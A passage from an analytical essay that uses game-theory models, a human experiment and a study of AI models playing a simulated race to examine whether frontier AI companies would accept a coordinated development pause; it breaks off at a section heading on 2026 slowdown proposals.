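Signing a statement requires giving up almost nothing, and a warning about a product's power can also advertise it. A sacrifice would be better evidence. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check how much it gave up.

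### The classification

The second column gives the most likely answer to the harder of the test's two questions, whether the firm would still build frontier AI if its rivals reliably stopped.

| | Would it still build? | Belief in value | Belief in danger | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet** (apart from DeepMind) | Yes, but more slowly | High | Moderate | Search is half of revenue; it held back its chatbot until ChatGPT appeared | Medium |
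| **Google DeepMind** | Yes, if Alphabet paid | Very high | High | Its founders wanted AGI before there was a race | Fairly high |
| **Microsoft** | Data centres yes, frontier models perhaps not | High | Moderate | Scott's 2019 email; strong cloud demand | Medium |
| **Meta** | Unclear | Very high | Low to moderate | Fear of a rival's closed system; superintelligence as a stated goal | Low |
| **Amazon** | Yes, for its customers | High, mostly commercial | Rarely discussed | Unfilled orders; Jassy expects many good models | Medium |
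| **Apple** | No, and it mostly stays out now | Moderate | Rarely discussed | Small capex; it uses Google's AI | Fairly high |
| **OpenAI** | Yes | Very high | High | Its charter; it depends on income from AI | Medium |
| **Anthropic** | Yes, but more slowly | Very high | Very high | Amodei's essays; it depends on income from AI | Medium |
| **xAI** | Probably, but more slowly | High | High | Musk's remarks in 2023 | Low |

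The table's rows for Alphabet, Anthropic and xAI all say "more slowly", but for different reasons. Alphabet would slow down because it had less to fear for its search business, while Anthropic and xAI would have less reason to worry about who reached AGI first. An agreement among American companies might satisfy Alphabet, whose main competitors for search users and advertisers are American. It would reassure Anthropic much less, because Amodei also fears authoritarian governments.

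Meta's row is the most likely to be wrong, because Zuckerberg alone controls the company and has given both kinds of reason. Private documents would be better evidence than anything he tells investors, but they can take years to become public. Scott's email came out only in 2024, during the US government's antitrust case against Google, nearly five years after he sent it.

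## Would a defensive investor accept a pause that binds everyone?

Companies that invest for different reasons should respond differently to the offer of a pause, and simple games can show how. Suppose two companies each choose whether to invest in frontier AI or pause, and each one's profit depends on both choices. The table gives illustrative profits for three kinds of company, each facing a rival of the same kind.

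| | Both pause | Both invest | It invests alone | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defensive** | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **Opportunistic** | 10 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| **Conviction-driven, sees no danger** | 8 | 12 | 15 | 0 |

All three earn nothing if they pause while the rival invests, so none of them would pause alone.

### How each company would choose

The defensive company would match a pause, because it earns 10 if both pause and only 8 if it invests alone. It would also match investment, because it earns 6 if both invest and 0 if it pauses alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Joint pausing and joint investing are both stable, and which one the companies reach depends on how much they trust each other. If the company thinks its rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 10p on average and investing is worth 8p + 6(1 − p). Pausing is better when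 p is above 0.75.

The opportunistic company also prefers a joint pause to a race, but it would earn most if only its rival paused, so it invests no matter what its rival does. Two such companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which they earn 6 each when they could both have earned 10. More trust would not help them, because even a company certain its rival would pause would earn 12 by investing and 10 by pausing.

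The conviction-driven company earns 12 in a race and 8 in a joint pause, so it has no reason to want an agreement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calls games with this ordering "Deadlock".

The AI race is often described as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the term in July 2026 because everyone might be safer slowing down together, but any lab that slowed alone risked defeat. Those conditions fit an assurance game just as well. When Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said in January that they would favour a pause that all their competitors joined, they were comparing a joint pause with a race. A defensive company and an opportunistic one would both give that answer. To tell them apart, we would need to know what a lab would do if its rivals had stopped.

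*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is an assurance game, because the race is so dangerous that each state would rather stop if the other did. This may be right, but then whether a defensive investor would accept a pause depends on how much danger each state sees in the race.

### A result that is almost true by definition

Under the two-part test, an investor is defensive if it would drop its spending once its rivals reliably stopped. Such a company must earn more from a joint pause than from investing alone. It normally also earns at least as much from investing alone as from investing alongside a rival, since rivals take customers. It therefore earns more from a joint pause than from a joint race, and would accept a pause that bound everyone.

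This conclusion relies on only one assumption about AI, that the company gains nothing from its rivals' spending, and that assumption can be false. Amazon, for example, rents computing power to other AI developers, who might buy less of it during a pause.

It is harder to know whether any company is really defensive or would seize the lead if it could. The defensive and opportunistic companies in the table differ only in their profit from investing alone, which nobody can observe while every rival is investing. Past behaviour gives some reason for suspicion. Two bidders in Germany's 3G auction kept bidding when they could have settled, and the truce that Microsoft sought with Netscape would have restrained only Netscape.

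A company can also turn from defensive to opportunistic as the technology improves. An incumbent gains little from being the only company with a slightly better chatbot, but a few months as the only company with a model that can do most of the research on its successor might be worth more than the incumbent's whole existing business. A company that would have honoured a pause in 2023 might therefore break one now.

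The two-part test classifies the opportunistic company as conviction-driven because it would invest whether or not its rivals did. But that company gains as much from a binding pause as the defensive company does, so counting only defensive investors would understate the support for an enforceable pause.

### What danger does to a believer

The conviction-driven company in the table sees no danger in AI. Suppose instead it thinks that investment by either company might cause a disaster that leaves it with nothing, and let s be the chance that no disaster happens. A race is then worth 12s to it, investing alone is worth 15s, and a joint pause is still worth 8.

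The company prefers a joint pause to a race when 12s is less than 8, that is, when s is below about 0.67. If s is between 0.53 and 0.67, the company is in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would like a joint pause but would still invest if its rival paused. Below about 0.53, investing alone is worth less than 8, so the company would pause if its rival did.

A company that believes in AI still has to trust its rival to pause. If it sees a 50% chance of disaster, it should pause only if it is at least 92% sure that the rival will too. If it sees a 70% chance, it needs to be only 51% sure, which is less than the defensive company needs. So a company that believes in AI can be the hardest to bring into a pause or the easiest, depending on how much danger it sees.

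Few executives would admit to believing the probability of disaster is this high. Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–20%, which would not be enough to make the company in this example want a pause. But the thresholds depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a pause costs the company a third of what it would earn in a safe race. If it could keep selling its existing models and the pause mostly postponed its profits, a joint pause might be worth 10 instead of 8. The second is that the company's leaders consider a disaster no worse than losing the race, so both count as zero. Leaders who cared about the people a disaster would harm might count it as −20.

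| | It prefers a joint pause to a race if the danger is above | It would not exploit a paused rival if the danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 33% | 47% |
| **A joint pause is worth 10** | 17% | 33% |
| **A disaster counts as −20** | 12.5% | 20% |

The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has a similarly low threshold, with joint safety paying better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Two players who always develop safely earn 59 each over the whole game, while two who always develop unsafely can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster.

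An investor's reason to want a pause depends on how much of the danger it would remove. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% but thinks a pause would lower it only to 18% has much less reason to want one than someone who thinks it would remove most of the danger.

Tan's more basic objection is that a disaster that would hit every developer equally does not affect any developer's decision. In the games here, if the rival is going to invest anyway and the danger is the same whether one company invests or two, a company faces that danger even if it pauses, so fear of the disaster gives it no reason to hold back. Tan describes a "suicide region" in which developers deploy as early as they can even though they expect to lose by it.

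The objection is correct for a company whose rival is certain to race, but it doesn't apply to a binding pause, which removes the danger from both companies. It also assumes that one more racer adds nothing to the risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. They set the risk from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers, and ask how bad a catastrophe must seem before each state would rather pause. If it seems bad enough, a state will pause even while its rival races. If it seems less bad, a pause depends on trust or fails, and a race is most likely when the two states are nearly level.

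Fudenberg and Koh find much the same ordering in a model where firms can change their speed at any time. When danger is low, racing is stable but lasting joint restraint isn't. Racing stops being stable when danger is high, while their pacing strategy becomes stable, and at intermediate levels either can happen. The firms in the model care only about profit, so executives don't have to be public-spirited to want a slowdown.

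Companies that disagree about the danger are harder to coordinate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company that underestimates the risk sees more to gain from exploiting others' restraint. More cautious companies expect this and become less willing to hold back. Better evidence about the danger could therefore persuade some conviction-driven companies to accept a pause, but it would have little effect on a purely defensive one, which already wants a pause for other reasons.

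### Binding and voluntary pauses

If someone can stop both companies, neither can invest alone or end up pausing alone, so each only has to compare a joint pause with a joint race. Under a voluntary pause, each company also has to consider what it could gain by cheating and what it would lose if its rival cheated.

| | Voluntary pause | Binding pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive** | Keeps it if at least 75% sure of its rival | Accepts |
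| **Opportunistic** | May sign, but breaks it | Accepts |
| **Conviction-driven, sees a danger below 33%** | Has no reason to keep it | Opposes |
| **Conviction-driven, sees a danger of 33–47%** | May sign, but breaks it | Accepts |
| **Conviction-driven, sees a danger above 47%** | Keeps it if sure enough of its rival | Accepts |

Many proposals fall between these extremes. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four ways to get developers to pause when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, give a shared auditor the power to call a pause, or be required by law to pause. Alaga and Schuett warn that a company could choose to break a contract and pay the penalty.

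The games give a rough idea of how large the penalty would have to be. The opportunistic company gains 2 by investing while its rival pauses. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the fine must exceed 4 to deter it. The conviction-driven company that sees no danger gains 7, so the fine would have to exceed 14 at the same odds, nearly everything it would earn by investing alone. Few companies would sign a contract with a penalty like that, and Alaga and Schuett doubt that frontier developers would sign any legally binding pausing agreement.

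A smaller penalty can still help. If every company that invests is certain to pay a fine of 3, the opportunistic company's profit falls to 9 if it invests alone and 3 if both companies invest. It is then in an assurance game and will pause if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will too, just like the defensive company without a fine. If the fine exceeds 6, it will pause whatever its rival does.

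A defensive company needs reassurance more than the threat of punishment. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is greater trust, and the other four are changes to the value of each possible outcome. For example, if the defensive company could resume work as soon as it caught its rival cheating, pausing alone might be worth 3 instead of 0, and the trust it needed would fall from 75% to 60%. The same change would not be enough to make the opportunistic company pause. Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

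Such measures work only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. Even then, each company may want to be the second to stop, as Fudenberg and Koh show in their earlier model.

### Whether to believe a company that says it would pause

A defensive company that doubts its rival may invest even if both would rather pause. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how a very small doubt can be enough. In its model, two governments each prefer that neither buys new weapons, but there is a small chance that either would buy them regardless.

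The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose 5% of companies would always invest, and another 10% would pause only if they were more than 95% sure their rival would too. They can't be that sure, so they also invest, which raises the chance that a rival invests to 15%. Companies that need to be more than 85% sure then invest as well, and so on until everyone is investing. This chain reaction happens only if companies vary enough in how sure they need to be. If all the others needed to be exactly 75% sure, the 5% would not make them invest.

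Baliga and Sjöström also find that talking can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero if governments that would always arm are rare enough. Talking helps in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would arm whatever the other promised.

In their model, governments that would always arm use conciliatory language because they want the other side to disarm. Peaceful governments use it too. Tough language comes from governments in between, which mainly want to match what the other side does and will accept a higher risk of an arms race to find out what that is.

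If AI companies behave similarly, an executive's support for a pause is weak evidence that the company would keep to one, and an executive who rejects a pause might still pause if rivals did. Baliga and Sjöström give an example of insincere restraint. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its navy to 35% of the size of Britain's, when Hitler was signing treaties he did not intend to keep. A better sign of a company's sincerity would be an action that makes cheating harder, such as letting in inspectors before its rivals do.

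### Rivals that don't sign

The strongest practical objection to these games is that they have only two players, while a real agreement would leave some developers out. Alaga and Schuett warn that even one developer who doesn't take part might cause severe harm. Outsiders also make it harder for signatories to trust that everyone who matters will pause. If a defensive company has five rivals, and any one of them could ruin a pause, it has to be about 94% sure that each will pause to be 75% sure that they all will. With ten rivals, it has to be about 97% sure of each.

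Chinese developers are the most important potential outsiders. Amodei's September essay proposed coordination with authoritarian governments but also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese government rejected the plan. In December Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises China's government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). A defensive American company could hardly be 94% sure of China's restraint, although these statements don't prove that China would keep racing if American companies stopped, since nobody has offered it a pause on equal terms.

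How much this matters depends partly on how far behind the outsiders are. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the best models that anyone can download about four months behind the best closed ones. If outsiders kept up their current speed while the signatories paused completely, they would catch up in about four months. Catching up would take about eight months if the signatories continued at half speed, and about 16 months if they continued at three-quarters speed.

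Outsiders might not keep up their speed, though. A developer that is behind can copy methods that already work, but it would have to do more of its own research once it reached the frontier. mtslive suggests in *America First* that many foreign models may depend on the published capabilities of American ones, in which case slowing the Americans would slow everyone. The article presents this as speculation and says that nobody has measured it. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese laboratories are also short of computing power because of American export controls and limited capital. This shortage gives a partial agreement more time, but the agreement would then depend on export controls that make China less likely to join.

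Start-ups are a smaller problem in the short run, because existing companies could see a new one acquiring the chips and power it needed. But a start-up with no older business has much to lose from a binding pause and little to gain. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown would strengthen the largest AI companies just as others were trying to catch up.

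A pause among American companies might still satisfy Alphabet, whose main rivals are American, but only until foreign models caught up.

### What a pause would leave in place

The games also assume that the two companies are equals. A company that is behind might get only 5 from a joint pause, because it would have to stay behind, and would then prefer a race that gave it 6. Roussel and colleagues model a race with a similar outcome, in which the leader chooses to pause and the laggard keeps going. Alaga and Schuett suggest that some companies that are behind might instead try to trigger a pause in order to catch up, which would work only if the pause restrained the leader more than it restrained them. Leaders' motives are open to suspicion too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown.

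A limit on training would also leave companies free to compete in other ways, which might put off defensive investors. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete in research and development. During a pause, they could keep spending on new products and on the computing power to run them. If this reduced the defensive company's profit from a joint pause from 10 to 9, the company would need to be 86% sure that its rival would pause too, instead of 75%. If it reduced the profit to 8, the company would gain nothing by pausing even if it were certain its rival would. A conviction-driven company, by contrast, would find a pause easier to accept if it could keep selling products.

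A defensive company that sees no danger in AI has only money to gain from a pause. In the example that introduced the two-part test, the incumbent would gain 35 from a pause, because it would save the 30 that the model costs and keep only 5 in revenue that it would otherwise lose to rivals. It has no reason to care whether anyone uses the pause to make AI safer.

Companies could disagree about when to end the pause. A conviction-driven company that had paused because of the danger would want to resume once researchers had dealt with it. The defensive incumbent would prefer that nobody ever resumed. If the companies voted on when to restart, the incumbent would have a reason to vote no however good the safety evidence was.

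## Why might firms that would all rather stop keep going?

The games in the last section gave each company a single choice between investing and pausing. Real companies can choose again every month and react when a rival slows down. This ought to make a slowdown easier, because a company that stops can hope its rivals will notice and stop too. In two 2026 papers, *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examined when that hope is justified. In both papers' models, two firms that care only about profit can keep racing even though each would earn more if they stopped or slowed down together.

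### How far a race goes

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm's level of technology and falls to zero once both firms have stopped. They then keep earning profits from the technology they already have.

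A firm that continues for another year raises its later profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It gains from continuing as long as that percentage is larger than the hazard rate, which is the yearly chance of that loss. If the hazard rate is 5%, the firm should continue when another year would raise its later profits by 8% and stop when the increase would be 3%.

The gain from another year depends on how advanced the rival is, and Fudenberg and Koh use this to bound how far the technology gets. The lower limit is the point where a monopolist would stop. The upper limit is the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if it assumed the rival would advance no further. While both firms are racing, that assumption is too optimistic, because the rival keeps up and takes back much of the gain.

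If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will race past the upper limit. Beyond that point, even a firm racing alone would rather stop, so the first firm to stop can count on the other to follow. Before that point, if one firm stopped, its rival would keep going and pull ahead.

In an example with invented numbers, two firms split a market in proportion to their years of development, so a firm with t1 years earns a share of t1 / (t1 + t2), and the hazard rate is 5% a year. When both firms have t years, continuing raises a firm's share at a proportional rate of 1 / (2t) a year. This rate is 25% after two years, 10% after five and 5% after ten, when it equals the hazard rate, so the race lasts at most ten years. A monopolist would stop at once because it already has the whole market, so all the development in this race is defensive.

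At an interest rate of 5%, each firm's half of the market is worth ten times the market's annual profit if both firms stop at the start. If they race for ten years, it is worth only 6.8 times that profit, mainly because there is a 39% chance of disaster before they stop. Yet neither firm can do better by stopping early on its own. If one stopped after five years, its rival would continue for almost three more, and the firm that stopped would end up with 39% of the market and a value of 6.2 times annual profit.

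The race lasts longer if capability also makes the market grow.

| Market growth from each year of development | A monopolist stops after | Two rivals stop after at most | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 years | 10 years | 39% |
| **3%** | 0 years | 25 years | 71% |
| **6%** | Never | Never | Certain eventually |

With 3% growth, the race is still entirely defensive, because a monopolist facing a 5% hazard rate would not develop the technology. With 6% growth, the race is conviction-driven, because even a monopolist would continue.

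These results depend on the danger ending when the firms stop. If the technology they have already built stays dangerous, stopping only prevents the danger from growing. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case no hazard rate, however high, can end a race unless it is rising. Two firms facing a constant and permanent 5% hazard rate would never stop in this example, because the danger would be the same either way. A pause in training is therefore more attractive to a company that fears accidents in building new models than to one that thinks existing models are dangerous.

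### What if nobody notices that a firm has stopped?

A firm that stops may have to wait before its rival finds out. Until then, it loses ground and still faces the danger from its rival's work. If the wait is long enough, two firms can race forever even though each would stop if it saw the other stop.

Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for how long firms must take to notice that a rival has stopped for an endless race to be possible. It assumes that each year of a firm's own development raises its profit by a constant percentage and each year of its rival's lowers it by another. If the hazard rate is 10%, the interest rate is 5%, and a firm's profit rises by 8% for each year of its own development and falls by 4% for each year of its rival's, an endless race is possible only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice. If the harm from the rival is 8%, the threshold rises to 25 years.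 It is higher for defensive firms because a race in which their gains cancel out is worth less to them. It is hard to imagine a frontier AI company hiding a complete halt for 15 years, so slow detection alone probably doesn't explain the race.

Shorter delays cause a milder problem. Each firm wants to stop second, because the firm that stops second keeps a lead. Both may therefore hold out past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. When the delay is short, the lead is small and holding out is expensive, so the firms don't go far past that point. Halving the delay roughly halves the maximum overshoot.

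Lack of trust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. Such a rival need not really be irrational, since a conviction-driven company that sees no danger would behave in the same way. The result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster.
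- With medium trust, the firms may stop together immediately or race forever. Neither is willing to stop first.
- With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems too likely to hold out. Two firms that are both willing to stop may still race forever, but this becomes much less likely as trust rises.

Firms sometimes need surprisingly little trust in each other. In the paper's main example the danger is extreme, with a 63% chance of disaster in the first year if we treat the model's unit of time as a year. If firms take two years on average to notice a stop, trust is low below about 9% and high above about 17%. With the earlier example's milder figures (a 10% hazard rate and 4% harm from the rival) and a six-month delay, there is no middle zone between low and high trust, and firms need to be at least 28% sure of each other. If the harm from the rival is 7%, they need to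 be only 19% sure.

The defensive company in the last section had to be 75% sure of its rival before it would pause. One reason for the difference is that a willing rival in this model sees the stop and follows, whereas in the earlier game each company had to choose without seeing the other's choice. In the 28% example, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 16% if each is 50% sure of the other, and at most 1% if each is 80% sure.

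Faster monitoring can make it harder for firms to stop together. In the paper's main example, two firms that are each about 8% sure of the other can still agree to stop on the same day if each would need more than about 2.3 years to learn whether the other had stopped. If the news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, the agreement fails because each firm is tempted to keep racing for a while to check that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again. A monitoring system that takes a year to confirm a pause could therefore be worse than no system, at least between firms that barely trust each other.

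### Slowing down instead of stopping

The second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is closer to what the labs discussed in 2026, because its firms can choose any speed and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is danger only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research.

Let a be the percentage by which a year of racing raises a firm's own profit, and b the percentage by which a year of its rival's racing lowers it. If both race, their profits grow at a − b a year, but they face a disaster. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at only g × (a − b), but they face no danger. Pacing together is therefore at least as good as racing together when

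hazard rate ≥ (1 − g) × (a − b)

The hazard rate here is an average over the race, which Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard.

In this model, pacing is an equilibrium for two firms that start level with safety if each would be better off when both pace than when both race. If one races ahead, the other sees it immediately and races too, so the first firm gets only what it would have earned in a joint race. In a prisoner's dilemma, this joint benefit would not be enough to sustain pacing.

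But racing can also be an equilibrium. If a rival is certain to race, only a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down, and only until the rival catches up. The firm that slows down still suffers the harm b and gives up (1 − g) × a of its growth. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard rate exceeds (1 − g) × a. The next table shows the two cutoffs when a is 10% and safety advances at half the firms' top speed.

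| Harm from a rival's development (b) | Pacing is possible if the hazard rate is at least | Racing is possible if the hazard rate is no more than |
|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 4% | 5% |
| **5%** | 2.5% | 5% |
| **8%** | 1% | 5% |

In a purely defensive race, b is close to a, and firms can sustain pacing even when the hazard rate is low. But the upper cutoff stays the same, so firms could either pace or race across a wide range of hazard rates. Defensive motives therefore make it easier to sustain a slowdown that has already begun, but they do not start one.

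Suppose b is 8%, the hazard rate is 3% and the interest rate is 5%. Each firm is then worth 25 times its current annual profit if both pace and about 17 times if both race. A firm that paces while its rival races is worth only 9 times its profit. So if each firm expects the other to race, both will race, even though each would be worth about 50% more if both paced.

Faster safety research would make such a race harder to sustain, even without an agreement. If safety advanced at 80% of the firms' top speed instead of half, always racing would be an equilibrium only at hazard rates up to 2%. At 3%, a firm level with safety and ahead of its rival would gain by briefly slowing to safety's pace before racing again, even if the rival never slowed down. A firm level with its rival would not gain from this, because the danger would remain as the rival kept advancing.

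Pacing also has to begin before the firms get too far ahead of safety. With the original figures, two evenly matched firms would wait for safety to catch up only if it lagged by less than about seven years' worth of racing. With a larger gap, they would rather keep racing than pause for nearly 14 years while still exposed to the danger.

These results assume that firms can see each other's progress, but AI companies often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm can race in secret during the lag and keep the lead it gains even after its rival finds out and responds. Their formula gives the following limits for the same example.

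| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| **1.1%** | 7–8 months |
| **1.5%** | About 3 years |
| **3%** | About 14 years |
| **5% or more** | Any lag |

A few months of secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle only when the firms gain very little from pacing. But these limits assume fairly slow growth. If profits, danger and discounting all moved ten times as fast, each limit would shrink to a tenth, so a three-year limit would become less than four months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

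### When the disaster cancels out

In both Fudenberg and Koh models, a high enough hazard rate can end the race. Tan reaches the opposite conclusion for a race to deploy AGI. Both developers would suffer the same loss, D, if the AGI were unsafe. If the follower gets none of the AGI's value V, the leader's payoff is π × V − (1 − π) × D − I, where π is the chance that the AGI is safe and I is the cost of deploying it. The follower's payoff is −(1 − π) × D. The expected loss, (1 − π) × D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a developer compares them.

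Suppose the AGI is worth 50, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each developer 200. Leading is worth −10 and following −40, so each developer would rather lead, even though it expects a loss. If a disaster would cost 400, leading is worth −50 and following −80, so leading is still better by 30.

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. In the original example, if it believes the rival's AGI has only a 70% chance of being safe, its payoff from following is −60. It would then rather deploy a worthless AGI itself, for a payoff of −50, than let the rival go first. This extra incentive grows with the severity of the possible disaster. Tan calls it a "saviour premium" and cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of people who reason this way.

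Tan's payoffs don't include the case where neither developer deploys. If a binding pause let both hold back and get zero, each would prefer that to −10.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes that possibility in a model where two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated path to AGI, and exactly one gets there first. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c. Suppose getting there first is worth 100 and getting there second is worth 20. A cautious country has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates, and two countries on the same path have equal chances. The table shows one country's expected payoffs.

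| | The rival is cautious | The rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **The country is cautious** | 60 | 44 − c |
| **The country accelerates** | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 16 whatever the value of c, which is Tan's cancellation. If the rival is cautious, accelerating brings the same gain of 16 but creates a danger that was otherwise absent. When c is below 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does. When c is above 16, mutual caution is stable if both countries expect it, but mutual acceleration is also stable. In general, the threshold is (0.5 − x) × (A − B), where x is the cautious country's chance of winning and A and B are the values of being first and second.

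Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest over many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. In the example with c at 10, caution falls short by 6. If the countries must permanently commit to one path and the chance of AGI is 10% in each round, caution has to yield about 0.7 more per round before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 6 more. A country that accelerated would probably have better products, so I doubt that caution would yield more. Countries that can respond to each other can also cooperate by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does. In both cases, caution is easier to sustain while AGI still seems distant.

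### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in what a developer expects its rival to do after it stops. In Tan's model the rival deploys anyway, while in Fudenberg and Koh's models a rational rival sees the stop and responds to it, which is why monitoring and trust matter so much there. In Abraham and colleagues' model, each country chooses without seeing the other's choice, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. Tan accepts part of this contrast, saying that the Abraham model covers countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's own covers a race already under way.

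The models also differ in what a developer gains by being ahead. A leader in the Fudenberg and Koh examples earns somewhat more each year, while Tan's leader gets nearly everything at once. Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule would give an answer similar to Tan's if the prize were that large. Under that rule, a firm that expected another year of development to multiply its profit by ten would continue even if there was nearly a 90% chance of disaster during that year.

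Fudenberg and Koh's assumption of gradual gains fits today's market better, since a company that fell a few months behind would still have customers. Tan's assumption would fit a later stage, if one arrives, when automated AI research makes a short lead impossible to overcome. A company that thinks such a stage is close has less reason to hold back or to expect its rivals to.

Tan also expects monitoring to have different effects at different stages. While inspections show that nobody is close to AGI, a leader has time to work on safety. But if they show that one developer is about to deploy, a rival may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan would therefore combine inspections with an agreement to share the AGI's value. In the example above, the follower would need about 44% of that value for the developers to wait as long as their joint interest required. The alternative,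 a penalty for unsafe deployment, would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, and Tan concedes that no developer could put up that much money against a global catastrophe.

### How people behave in a simulated race

Real players may not reason as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested this with 338 people recruited online. The researchers paired them, and each person played a company racing to develop a technology. Each round, they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it.

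Playing unsafe raised the chance that the winner would lose everything. For someone who played unsafe in every round, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 7 each, compared with 59 if both were always safe.

Players often chose the unsafe option, even in the 90% group. The researchers' planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups showed no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. A standard simulation of how strategies spread predicts unsafe play at 98% in the 60% group and 2% in the 90% group. The researchers could reproduce the human results only by assuming that people chose much more randomly.

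The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. The odds that a player chose the unsafe option were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the round before. We would expect this from defensive players, but also from people who simply copy each other.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. But this result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. The pattern was also different for players who had just been unsafe. All the findings about rivals and race position came from unplanned analyses, and they do not establish cause and effect.

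Unlike in the AI race, only a winner in the experiment could suffer the setback, so a player who stayed safe was in no danger from an unsafe rival. The experiment therefore can't test Tan's prediction that people ignore a disaster that would hit everyone. The players also couldn't negotiate or sign an agreement. Still, the results suggest that making the danger greater may do less to slow a race than changing what each side sees its rival do.

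### How AI models behave in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game. They compared how often the models and people chose the unsafe option in the first five rounds, using 60 records of play from each model and 340 from people.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
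| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 73% |
| **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite** | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Each model's play varied much less than people's. A rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players.

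Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. In these races, a short description of the company's executive could reverse the effect of race position. With no description, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose the unsafe option 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

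The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. The researchers tested this in detail on a different and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Newer models may do much better. Even so, a model is a poor stand-in for a company's board if its choices change this much with a description of its executive.

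## How did companies respond to the slowdown proposals of 2026?

In 2026 the heads of most frontier firms took public positions on slowing down, which provide a rough test of whether defensive investors are easier to slow than others. The responses appear to contradict that hypothesis. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which exist to build advanced AI, backed a coordinated slowdown, while Meta, which has a large advertising business to protect, declined to. But most of the support required little of the companies, and they differ in other ways that could explain their positions.

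### From Davos to a speed limit

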